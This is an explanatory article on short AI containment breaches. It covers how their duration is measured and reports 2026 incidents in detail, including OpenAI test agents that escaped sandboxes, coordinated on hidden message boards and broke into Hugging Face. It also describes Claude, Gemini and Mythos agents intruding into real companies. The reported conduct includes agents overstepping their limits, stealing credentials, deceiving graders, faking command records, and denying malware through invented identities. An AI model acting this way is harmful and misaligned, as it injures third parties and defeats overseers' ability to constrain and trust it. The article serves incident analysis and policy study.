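# Brief AI containment breaches: when a short episode counts as loss of control

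## What a containment breach is and how its length is measured

A containment breach occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces an effect outside the limits its operator set. Loss of control is a state in which people cannot reliably direct, stop or correct an AI system. Everyday use doesn't distinguish between the two. In 2026 AI agents got out of the environments where developers were testing them, and ABC News described one such exit as a break from human control in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Some of these episodes end within minutes or hours, occasionally before anyone has noticed them. People disagree about whether such a short episode is a containment breach, a loss of control, both or neither, partly because "short" can refer to at least four different stretches of time.

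### Agents, sandboxes and limits

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces text. An agent is such a model connected to software that runs the commands it writes. The software returns the result of each command, and the model reads it and writes the next one, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes agents as systems that extend a language model through autonomous reasoning and the use of tools. The tools largely determine how much damage is possible. A bad command has no effect if the model has no tools to run it, but an agent with a command line and a network connection can delete a file or log in to somebody else's server.

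An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that developers produce through training. The weights are enough to run a copy, so anyone who obtains them effectively has the model. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a protected system, whether that data is model weights, passwords or customer records.

Before releasing agents, developers test them with evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a method of scoring. An evaluation run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the opening instruction until the agent finishes, gives up or runs out of allowed steps. Most runs take place in a sandbox. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines this as a "restricted, controlled execution environment" that keeps software away from any resource it isn't authorised to use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*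 (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that limit which programs an agent may execute and what effects it may have outside the sandbox. Some tasks have no internet connection, and in most the company intends to keep agents from communicating with one another.

These limits change from run to run. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the same incident that each run had its own container, with tools such as a command line and a browser, and that the strictness of the network rules depended on the workload. Some runs needed to browse the web or install software and others were supposed to do neither, so opening a public web page could be routine in one run and a breach in another. Recognising a breach therefore requires knowing what the operator had allowed, which is hard to establish if the operator never wrote it down.

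OpenAI also ran its hacking tests without some of the safeguards it applies to released products, because it wanted to measure the most a model could do. In such tests, containment depends more on the sandbox.

### An event and a state

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, defines the event precisely. He treats a run as a series of attempts that can end in authorised completion, in a safe stop (the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a human, and does nothing further) or in an escape, meaning an action with an effect the operator did not sanction. If the agent attempts such an action but the boundary holds, Bouke records a blocked attempt and the run continues. These categories do not depend on the agent's intentions.

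The chance of an escape at a given attempt *t* is then a product:

*e*ₜ = *a*ₜ × *b*ₜ

Here *a*ₜ is the probability that the agent makes an out-of-bounds attempt, and *b*ₜ is the probability that such an attempt takes effect. If one in ten of an agent's attempts is out of bounds, and the sandbox fails to block one in twenty of those, the agent escapes on one attempt in two hundred. Halving either probability halves the escape rate. Bouke cautions that the two factors do not cleanly separate the agent from its surroundings, because what an agent tries depends partly on what it finds there.

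In this model, an escape has no length because it ends the run, and the record shows the attempt at which it occurred. A single message to a forbidden address counts as a breach, which is complete once the message is sent. A blocked attempt is not a breach, but it may be a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Some completed breaches are also near misses.

Loss of control concerns what people are able to do, so it and a containment breach can each occur without the other. An agent may breach its sandbox and still obey the next command, or ignore every command to stop without having any effect outside its sandbox. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call loss of control a "hypothetical state" in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. A state has a beginning and an end, so we can ask how long it lasted, but the definition of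 a state sets no minimum length. Official definitions of loss of control differ on how hard it must be to regain control.

Not everyone would separate a containment breach from a loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts from a school of safety engineering in which a controller keeps a system within its safety constraints, and the system operates outside them because control has been lost. On this view, any breach of a safety constraint is already a loss of control, however brief. This view has some merit, since some safeguard must have failed for the effect to occur. But the failed safeguard may be a network rule while the command to stop still works, and an engineer deciding what to repair needs separate words for the two faults. Barrett and colleagues also point out that control often degrades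 long before an accident, as organisations grow complacent or their picture of the system goes out of date.

Others treat loss of control as a matter of degree, including *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect it. The study notes that a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails would technically qualify. A policy practitioner interviewed for the study called the term "poorly defined to date", which seems fair.

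A proposed minimum-duration rule counts an episode as loss of control only if it lasts longer than a set time. An episode begins with the system's first effect outside its limits and ends when the system is back within them or has stopped. The rule makes more sense if loss of control is a state than if it is an event, and either way, someone has to decide which time to measure.

### Four ways to time an episode

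Suppose a company uses an agent to tidy its internal documents and bars it from the company's password store. At noon on 1 March, because of a faulty permission setting, the agent opens the store and copies the password of a customer database into a shared folder. At 12:04 it returns to tidying documents, and it stays within its limits for the rest of the month. On 31 March an engineer reading old logs discovers what happened and sends a stop command, and the agent stops at once. Several other programs depend on the password, so the company can't change it until 1 April.

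| Measure | Runs from | Runs to | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | first out-of-bounds effect | the system's return within its limits, or its stop | 4 minutes |
| Detection time | first out-of-bounds effect | the moment someone notices | 30 days |
| Recovery time | first attempt to stop the system | success | practically zero |
| Duration of the lasting effect | copying of the password | change of the password | 31 days |

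Each row gives a valid duration for the incident, but the bottom figure, 31 days, is about eleven thousand times the top one, four minutes. A press office would presumably quote the shorter figure, even though customers whose records were in the database would care more about the longer one.

The security industry uses "dwell time" differently. Mandiant (2026), Google's incident-response business, uses it for the time that intruders remain undetected on a network. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and a median of 122 days for espionage cases. These figures are comparable to the 30 days in the example, not the 4 minutes. Comparing 4 minutes with 14 days would wrongly suggest that the agent was detected much sooner than a typical intruder, when it went unnoticed for about twice as long.

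If a breach goes undetected for long enough, the logs needed to measure its dwell time may also be deleted. Kutscher describes intrusions that went undetected for nearly 400 days at organisations that kept logs for only 90, so investigators could not see how the intruder had got in. If the company in the example deleted its logs after two weeks, the engineer would have found no logs of the breach on 31 March. The password would still have been in the shared folder, but no one could have said whether the agent had spent four minutes or four days out of bounds. A minimum-duration rule based on dwell time would therefore be hard to apply to breaches that the operator noticed late.

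The recovery time of practically zero shows only that the agent obeyed on 31 March, while doing ordinary work. Nobody tried to stop it at 12:02 on 1 March, so nobody knows whether it would have obeyed then. Even a perfectly obedient agent would have finished before a person could react. The stop command in the example came thirty days late, and Barrett and colleagues list wrong timing and wrong duration among the ways a control action can be unsafe. They expect both to be especially troublesome where an AI system works faster than the people controlling it.

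A lasting effect is a consequence that continues after the system has stopped or returned within its limits. Its duration hardly depends on the agent, and here it was set by the company's routine for changing passwords. Human intruders also exploit delays in replacing credentials. Kutscher reports that they collect long-lived login tokens and use secrets stolen from one software supplier to enter its customers' systems.

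Repetition also makes length harder to measure. If the agent had made the same four-minute visit on ten separate days, the visits could count as ten 4-minute episodes or one 40-minute episode. A rule with a 30-minute threshold would include them only if they were recorded as one episode.

### What "reversed" can mean

People who describe a breach as reversed may mean only that the agent stopped by itself, as the agent in the example did at 12:04. This can be a good sign if the agent recognised that it had strayed, withdrew and told its operator. But the agent may equally have stopped because it had got what it was after. Unless the agent reports itself, a log of its actions may look the same in both cases. Bouke's safe stop is different because the agent gives up before causing any out-of-bounds effect, so there is nothing to reverse.

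The word can also mean that people stopped the agent, directly or through an automatic monitor. Bouke distinguishes monitors that end a run from monitors that only observe it, and only the first kind can shorten an episode. An incident that has been stopped may also start again. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, writes about catastrophes on a national or global scale, but his sequence applies to small cases as well. Responders first halt the incident, then remove the threat, and finally repair the damage. He calls this last stage recovery, whereas recovery time, as used above, ends as soon as the system stops. He warns that if responders lift the emergency measures before removing the threat, they restore the conditions in which the incident began. The company in the example would do this if it restarted the agent on 2 April with the faulty permission still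 in place.

Saying that a breach has ended may also mean that someone has undone its effects, which is a much larger claim. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) rates scenarios partly by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt a harmful course of events once it has begun. Interrupting it means both keeping the system from doing further harm and halting any process it has already set off. The paper compares this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall without standing the fallen ones back up. One of its examples is a coding agent that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. Regaining control of the agent was simple, but recovering the data was a separate matter.

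Some effects can be undone completely. A backup restores a deleted file, and an administrator can change a setting back. Copying information is harder to undo. Suppose the engineer deletes the copied password from the shared folder on 31 March. Anyone who opened the folder during the month still knows the password, may have saved it elsewhere, and can use it until the company changes it. Changing the password is the better remedy because the old one stops working, but it doesn't undo a login on 15 March. Stolen model weights are worse because there is no password to change, and whoever has the file can run the model.

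The company will also struggle to prove that nobody looked at the data. NIST's *breach* entry, which concerns personal data, covers this by including cases where an unauthorised person "accesses or potentially accesses" the information. Under that wording, the opportunity to access the information is enough for a breach, even if the copy is later deleted. The entry also lists "loss of control" as a form of breach, meaning control over data. An incident report can therefore correctly record a loss of control in this sense even when the AI agent obeyed every command it received.

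### Tests, reports and laws

People have to decide whether a brief episode counts as loss of control when they score a test, file an incident report or apply a law, and there is no obvious reason for the answer to be the same each time.

A tester wants to know how a model tends to behave. The tester built the sandbox, knows its limits and can record every attempt, including blocked ones. As Bouke observes, benchmarks usually give a rate at a fixed number of steps, whereas an incident report describes a single run. The duration of a breach is of little use in testing. If the test software stops a run at the first forbidden effect, every breach will be short, and its length will reflect the speed of the software. A minimum-duration rule would then favor the model whose test software stops runs fastest.

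Someone filing an incident report has fewer facts and a different purpose, which is to warn others and help them avoid a repetition. On 31 March the engineer knows about the four minutes but not yet whether anyone has used the password. Waiting to be certain would defeat that purpose. Reporting every stray action also has a drawback. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf" over events that fall well short of loss of control, which could make people sceptical of the serious cases. For a report, detection time and lasting effects probably matter more than dwell time, since they show what the operator's monitoring missed and who may still be exposed.

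Legislators must choose their wording before a case arises, and a company that misreads it may face penalties. Stix and colleagues list texts that already refer to loss of control, including California's Senate Bill 53 and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. A lawyer applying such a term to the events of 1 March needs to establish more than that the agent left its limits. The lawyer may also have to decide whether the company had lost the ability to direct or stop the agent for those four minutes, and the only direct evidence is a command that worked thirty days later.

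## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Investigators have since published three detailed accounts, which cover different dates. OpenAI's technical report begins in April. Hugging Face's forensic reconstruction covers 9 to 13 July, and the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes its summary in the blog post *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, found in six days on OpenAI's premises. Nearly all its data date from 7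 July or later.

### The first message board

The agents' sandboxes were supposed to keep them apart. Many could install software, but only through Artifactory, a server that stores copies of software packages. OpenAI had given these agents a shared login, so one could leave a file on the server for an agent in another sandbox to read. On 12 May an agent in a training run couldn't find a file that its task required, so it left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI describes the result as a message board.

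By 26 May agents had also used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the message board and some forbidden internet access at about that time, but the activity continued. The note of 12 May is a debatable breach, because the agent used a login OpenAI had given it, though for an unintended purpose. The internet access of 26 May is a much clearer breach, and it came more than six weeks before the agents entered the production systems that run Hugging Face's live service.

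On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in software. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the Artifactory server both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

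It went on for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed the server late on 4 July. This time the responders found the administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a clean replacement on 6 July, which erased the board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The replacement kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), an agent reached a public website through it, and by that afternoon agents were leaving each other messages again. The main message board of the July incident began at about 23:00, when an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents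 OpenAI had launched eventually used this board, and that they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

Most of the agents on the board had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They soon worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any task, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers they got by cheating. Hundreds of agents looked for ways to deceive this grader, but OpenAI ran no such check, and they could have just submitted the answers. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that most of those joining at the peak mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, whereas Hugging Face's investigators believed that the agents wanted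 to steal the test solutions.

The first action that Hugging Face's investigators recovered is from 02:28 on 9 July. That day agents took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet, and used it as their base. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. At 04:38 on 11 July a doctored dataset caused one of Hugging Face's production servers to expose its secrets. Agents ran their first command on a production server at 16:07, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Late on 12 July they entered the company's private network, and early on 13 July they copied its source code. Hugging Face then cut them off. The last recovered action is from 14:14 that day.

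The agents did less damage than their level of access would have allowed. They opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the hacking tests, and Hugging Face found no other affected customer models, datasets or packages. But the agents also took passwords and keys for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, messaging platform and private network. The company had to revoke and replace them and rebuild the compromised machines.

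### What fits into an hour

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions spanning 107 hours and 46 minutes, an average of 163 an hour, or one every 22 seconds. A reporting rule with a one-hour grace period would ignore any episode that ended within an hour, so a group of agents working at this pace could take about 160 actions without triggering it.

The agents averaged about 47 actions an hour on 10 July, when they were mostly looking around, and 320 an hour on 11 July, based on daily counts in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze. Most of the actions achieved nothing, according to Hugging Face's report, as cited in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The number of actions is therefore a poor measure of harm, and describing the hour as 160 separate break-ins would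 be unfair.

The time the agents needed for one harmful step is more informative. On 11 July an agent uploaded the doctored dataset at 04:35. The server exposed its secrets at 04:38, and by 05:04, 29 minutes after the upload, working production credentials were on the message board. If Hugging Face had expelled the agents at 05:30, they would have spent less than an hour in its production systems. The intrusion would not have counted under a rule with a one-hour grace period, even though any agent reading the board would still have had the credentials.

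OpenAI's new procedures allow for delays of about this length. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The theft of 11 July could have happened within either half-hour. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the earlier activity in the sandbox and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is made in hindsight, but it suggests that a short response time is most useful when the response begins at the first breach rather than at the first serious harm.

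### How long did it last?

| What one counts | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single agent's run | its launch | its end | hours to several days |
| Access to Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July, 04:38 | 13 July, 14:14 | 2.4 days |
| The campaign that Hugging Face reconstructed | 9 July, 02:28 | 13 July, 14:14 | 4.5 days |
| The July message boards, until OpenAI began stopping the runs | 8 July, 16:01 | 19 July, 17:37 | 11 days |
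| All the message boards, from the first note | 12 May, 17:06 | 19 July, 17:37 | 68 days |

Published accounts use several of these lengths. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, posted to a discussion forum by skybrian, quotes Hugging Face as describing "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure". *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story carried by Global Issues, places the hack between May and July. Agents did use other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, but OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

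The 68 days also include a gap of about three days, from 5 to 8 July, when there was no board. Someone could reasonably count two episodes, one of 54 days and one of 11. But the second board was not an entirely fresh start. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board existed, and found that the model's more serious unauthorised exchanges with other agents rose sharply over one of the training runs. Erasing the server removed the old messages but did not change the model's weights. Agents running on that model then rebuilt the board by a different method, putting their messages in folder names.

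### A group that outlasts its members

The attack on Hugging Face was about 700 overlapping episodes if the system is a single agent, but only one if the system is the whole group. The group could continue after any member stopped because the members kept what they needed outside themselves.

PHASEONE10841, for example, had a limited compute budget. About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent reported having the same task and a much larger budget. The older agent sent it a file of notes on the other agents' discoveries and current projects. The new agent adopted a version of the older agent's name and later directed hundreds of agents.

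Stolen logins spread the same way. An agent that started on 12 July didn't have to repeat the break-in of 11 July, because it could read the logins on the board. The attackers had also installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. The script could keep running under different agents, as long as one of them posted commands where it checked.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them but don't know what it was. Activity fell, but the intrusion continued for almost 37 more hours, during which agents entered the private network and stole the source code.

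The agents also left working tools behind. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut out the attackers, OpenAI was testing agents that ran on a different unreleased model. These agents found a signing key and code for forging logins that earlier agents had left on Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Timing each agent separately would make this look like a new, short episode, even though it depended on a theft from the week before.

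Treating the group as one system creates the different problem of deciding which agents belong to it. About 500 agents used the main board without joining the attack. The agent that asked for a missing file on 12 May had done nothing comparable to the theft of source code two months later. It seems best for an incident report to give the length of the group's activity and list the serious steps separately, with their times. A minimum-duration rule applied to individual runs would do worse than either, because a one-day threshold would include some agents and leave out others that had used the same stolen logins.

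### Who knew, and who stopped it

Hugging Face ended the intrusion without knowing whose agents it was fighting. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July. The agents had done most of their work over the weekend. According to noze, several of the company's security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but nobody had connected these signs or raised their priority in time. By 16 July Hugging Face had informed law enforcement but still didn't know which AI model was responsible.

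OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible either. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI received its own alert at 12:03 on 19 July, about agents attacking its internal systems. While investigating on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, although California's reporting law did not require a report.

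OpenAI's detection time depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. Nobody at OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion until nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. But the on-call staff had known about the message board and the route into the network since 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered those systems. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board even after the outage in early July.

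None of the three accounts describes an agent refusing or evading a command to stop. This is weaker evidence of control than it may seem, because for most of the episode nobody at OpenAI gave such a command. On 27 June staff chose not to give one. On 5 July they shut down the server that the agents were misusing, but restarted the tests two days later. On 19 July responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime agents had read 956 stored secrets, taken control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. One agent had also solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

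The shutdown worked, but it didn't reach everything at once. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but they later identified another version and shut that down on 29 July. Nothing suggests that this version resisted. OpenAI apparently didn't have a complete list of what was running, so it didn't know everywhere it needed to send a stop command. The company is now building tools to halt tests by model, task or type of work.

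Hugging Face had no command to stop the agents. It could only revoke credentials, close network connections, and ask Modal, where the agents had their base, to remove them. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their logins had stopped working. One guessed that a server was overloaded and decided to wait, while another posted on the board that the token was dead. If loss of control means that people cannot reliably stop a system, then whether control was lost on 12 July depends on which people are meant. OpenAI could probably have stopped the agents but didn't know that it needed to, while Hugging Face had good reason to stop them but could only try to lock them out.

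Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, none of which did. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked the record of some commands. All the examples of this faking that the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the grader, not their human overseers. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

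### Was it a loss of control?

In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". Its later technical report describes "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", meaning that under unusual conditions the models pursued aims their developer did not intend. The report doesn't use the term "loss of control". Wijk and colleagues refer to a hacking incident and to misalignment. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, so they could not judge how much control it had kept.

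The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 independent experts, came closest to calling the incident a loss of control. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announces the panel's first brief, which is about the incident. By the panel's definition, people have lost control of an autonomous system when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together in a real system that summer.

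The panel does not say that control was lost. It separates what the incident shows from what more capable agents might do later, and it does not predict a severe loss of control. But it also finds that halting this incident is no assurance that people can keep control of AI agents. That seems right, since one late success is little evidence of reliability.

Taken literally, the panel's definition might support a stronger verdict, because it joins its verbs with "or", so failing at any one of them is enough. OpenAI did not reliably constrain the agents, which got past its limits in May, in June and again in July after a repair. It didn't reliably direct them either. Each agent had instructions to use only one specified weakness, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One decided not to take part. Another noted that its task was impossible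 and its peers were already taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." OpenAI kept only the ability to stop the agents, and didn't use it on the ExploitGym runs until 19 July.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel wrongly treats the breach as mainly a fault in the models. They attribute it to a failure of "corporate and environmental oversight" and argue that talk of losing control draws attention away from the company's legal liability. Schneier similarly asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped from its author.

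The decision of 27 June is strong evidence for this view. OpenAI's staff had traced an alert to a particular test but let the test continue, which looks more like failing to use control than losing it. The company had also given many agents the same login and turned off safeguards that it applies to its products. The panel says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked.

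Better oversight would probably have ended the episode in June, but poor oversight does not explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack that many of them recognised as out of bounds, so the objection does not refute that part of the panel's case. Calling the event a loss of control does not excuse the company, just as losing control of a car does not excuse the driver. Tucker and colleagues have a stronger argument if their worry is that the phrase will lead regulators to look only for a technical fix.

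## Short intrusions in tests by Anthropic, Google and others

After OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its own hacking tests for similar cases. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, it found six in which Claude had got into another organisation's real systems. In four of the six, Claude got into the same organisation's systems, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

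All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information, called the flag. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, built the exercises. The prompt told each agent that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the agents could reach the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

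In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that corrected parts of this account and added a fourth incident. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic doesn't say how much of that time the agents spent in systems they should not have entered, but the numbering of their actions allows a rough estimate.

### The first three incidents

The incident with the worst effects may also have been the shortest. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking its fictional target without finding the flag, then came across a real company with a nearly identical name. Over the next 150 or so actions, it downloaded the email addresses of all the company's users, collected chat histories and deleted an account. It lost access when the company's server stopped responding. If the run's 2,074 actions were evenly spaced, the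 intrusion lasted between 45 minutes and two and a half hours. The company may be able to restore the deleted account from a backup, but it can't make the chat histories private again.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it within an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter the firm's live database.

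The one-hour figure covers only the time the package was public. The agent had reached the internet at action 30 of 1,881. It spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out. Anthropic's September assessment originally said the package was public for about 90 minutes, which the company then corrected to less than an hour. A rule with a one-hour threshold would have counted the package before that correction but not after it.

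The third incident involved an unreleased research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the agent looked for a replacement. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and got into one company's systems, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. It stopped about 470 actions after it began attacking machines near its old target, when it recognised the name of a real company and declared it out of scope. Those actions made up about a third of the run, or between 3.5 and 12 hours on the same rough assumption.

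Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all its hacking tests that day. By 24 July it had identified the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

### Agents that stopped by themselves

In July Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as one reason for cautious optimism. Its researchers later tested how reliably the model would stop by replaying the run many times from the point where the model had recognised the company's name, allowing up to ten further actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays, and Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

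How long an episode lasts at a stopping rate of 5.5% depends on whether the model's decisions are independent. If the model has a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, half of runs would stop within about 120 actions, and in one run in ten the model would still be attacking after 400. If the decisions are strongly correlated, as they would be if a model that has produced a reason to continue tends to keep relying on it, some runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

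Google's Gemini also stopped by itself after entering three companies' websites during an Irregular test in May. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, told The Verge that the model guessed credentials for sites it took to be part of the test, and that it stopped in all three instances. "In this case, the model acted appropriately," she said (Bot Mutiny, *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test*, 2026). Google called the episode a case of mistaken identity and disclosed nothing until the Wall Street Journal asked, because it didn't regard the episode as misalignment. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, blamed a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner but still called the event a hack.

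*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. Google was the last of the four to acknowledge this publicly. It saw no misalignment because the model had stopped, and therefore saw nothing to disclose. But the model had already guessed its way into three real companies' sites, and those companies had the same interest in knowing about it whether or not it then stopped.

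Three stops out of three are better evidence than one out of one, but Anthropic's replays are a reason not to rely heavily on either. Bouke classes Gemini's behaviour as safe stopping and the research model's as stopping after the harm had begun. This distinction is hard to defend, because Gemini had also logged in before it realised where it was. Bouke defines a safe stop as one that comes before any out-of-bounds effect, so neither model's behaviour qualifies. Both models stopped after a breach had already happened, which is still better than continuing and worth recording.

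### The agent that could not give up

The fourth incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic missed it in July because its first search had overlooked a set of transcripts. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally created an address conflict on the network, which made its target unreachable. The agent recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort it, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software that ran the test. The agent tried to give up seven more times during the run.

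It also kept looking for the flag. It found a way onto the internet and entered a third party's machine, where a password in a file gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The session ended when the agent ran out of tokens, the units of text developers use to measure a model's usage.

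Loss of control concerns what people can do, and nobody at Anthropic tried to stop this run. Staff could presumably have ended it from outside at any time, as the token limit eventually did. The agent tried to stop but couldn't, because the command it had been given for ending a hopeless task didn't work. Anthropic had therefore lost one of its safety mechanisms without knowing it. A working command would probably also have alerted staff that the exercise was broken. The episode looks like a containment breach made worse by an operator's mistake, and it doesn't show that people were unable to stop the agent.

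Bouke's way of recording such a case is useful because it separates the probability that an agent attempts to stop from the probability that it does stop. The two are equal only if the test software acts on every attempt. Here the agent attempted to stop eight times and never succeeded. In a log that recorded only outcomes, it would look the same as an agent that never tried.

The broken command does not excuse the intrusion, because the agent could have waited, or repeated the command until its tokens ran out, without touching anyone else's machine. The agent raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning passages, and it did not ask in any of them whether it had permission. Even so, Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the other three, mainly because of the attempts to abort.

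One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that the research model would have been more likely to stop if it had had a working way to end the task. Researchers replayed its run with an added instruction that it could end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. The model did so within four turns in every replay that started when its target shut down. It did so within ten turns in only 40% of the replays that started later, when it was already reasoning about whether it was on the real internet.

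### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. In the exercise, seven models worked on two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in all.

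The overall rate of 8% doesn't describe any of the models well. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

AISI's rate is also nearly two thousand times Anthropic's six in 141,006, but Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into somebody's real systems, while AISI included failed attempts, which made up most of its count. AISI's agents also had an open connection and a very hard task, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI notes that the faulty prompt isn't a full explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

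In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 mistook a public software project for part of its task and tried to get malicious code into it. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report that runs to 34.5 hours. The agent created a second account to endorse its own code and emailed both maintainers under invented identities. When Sinan Can Demir, 24, warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it and backed up the denial from the second account, as SC Media also reports. A maintainer rejected the code.

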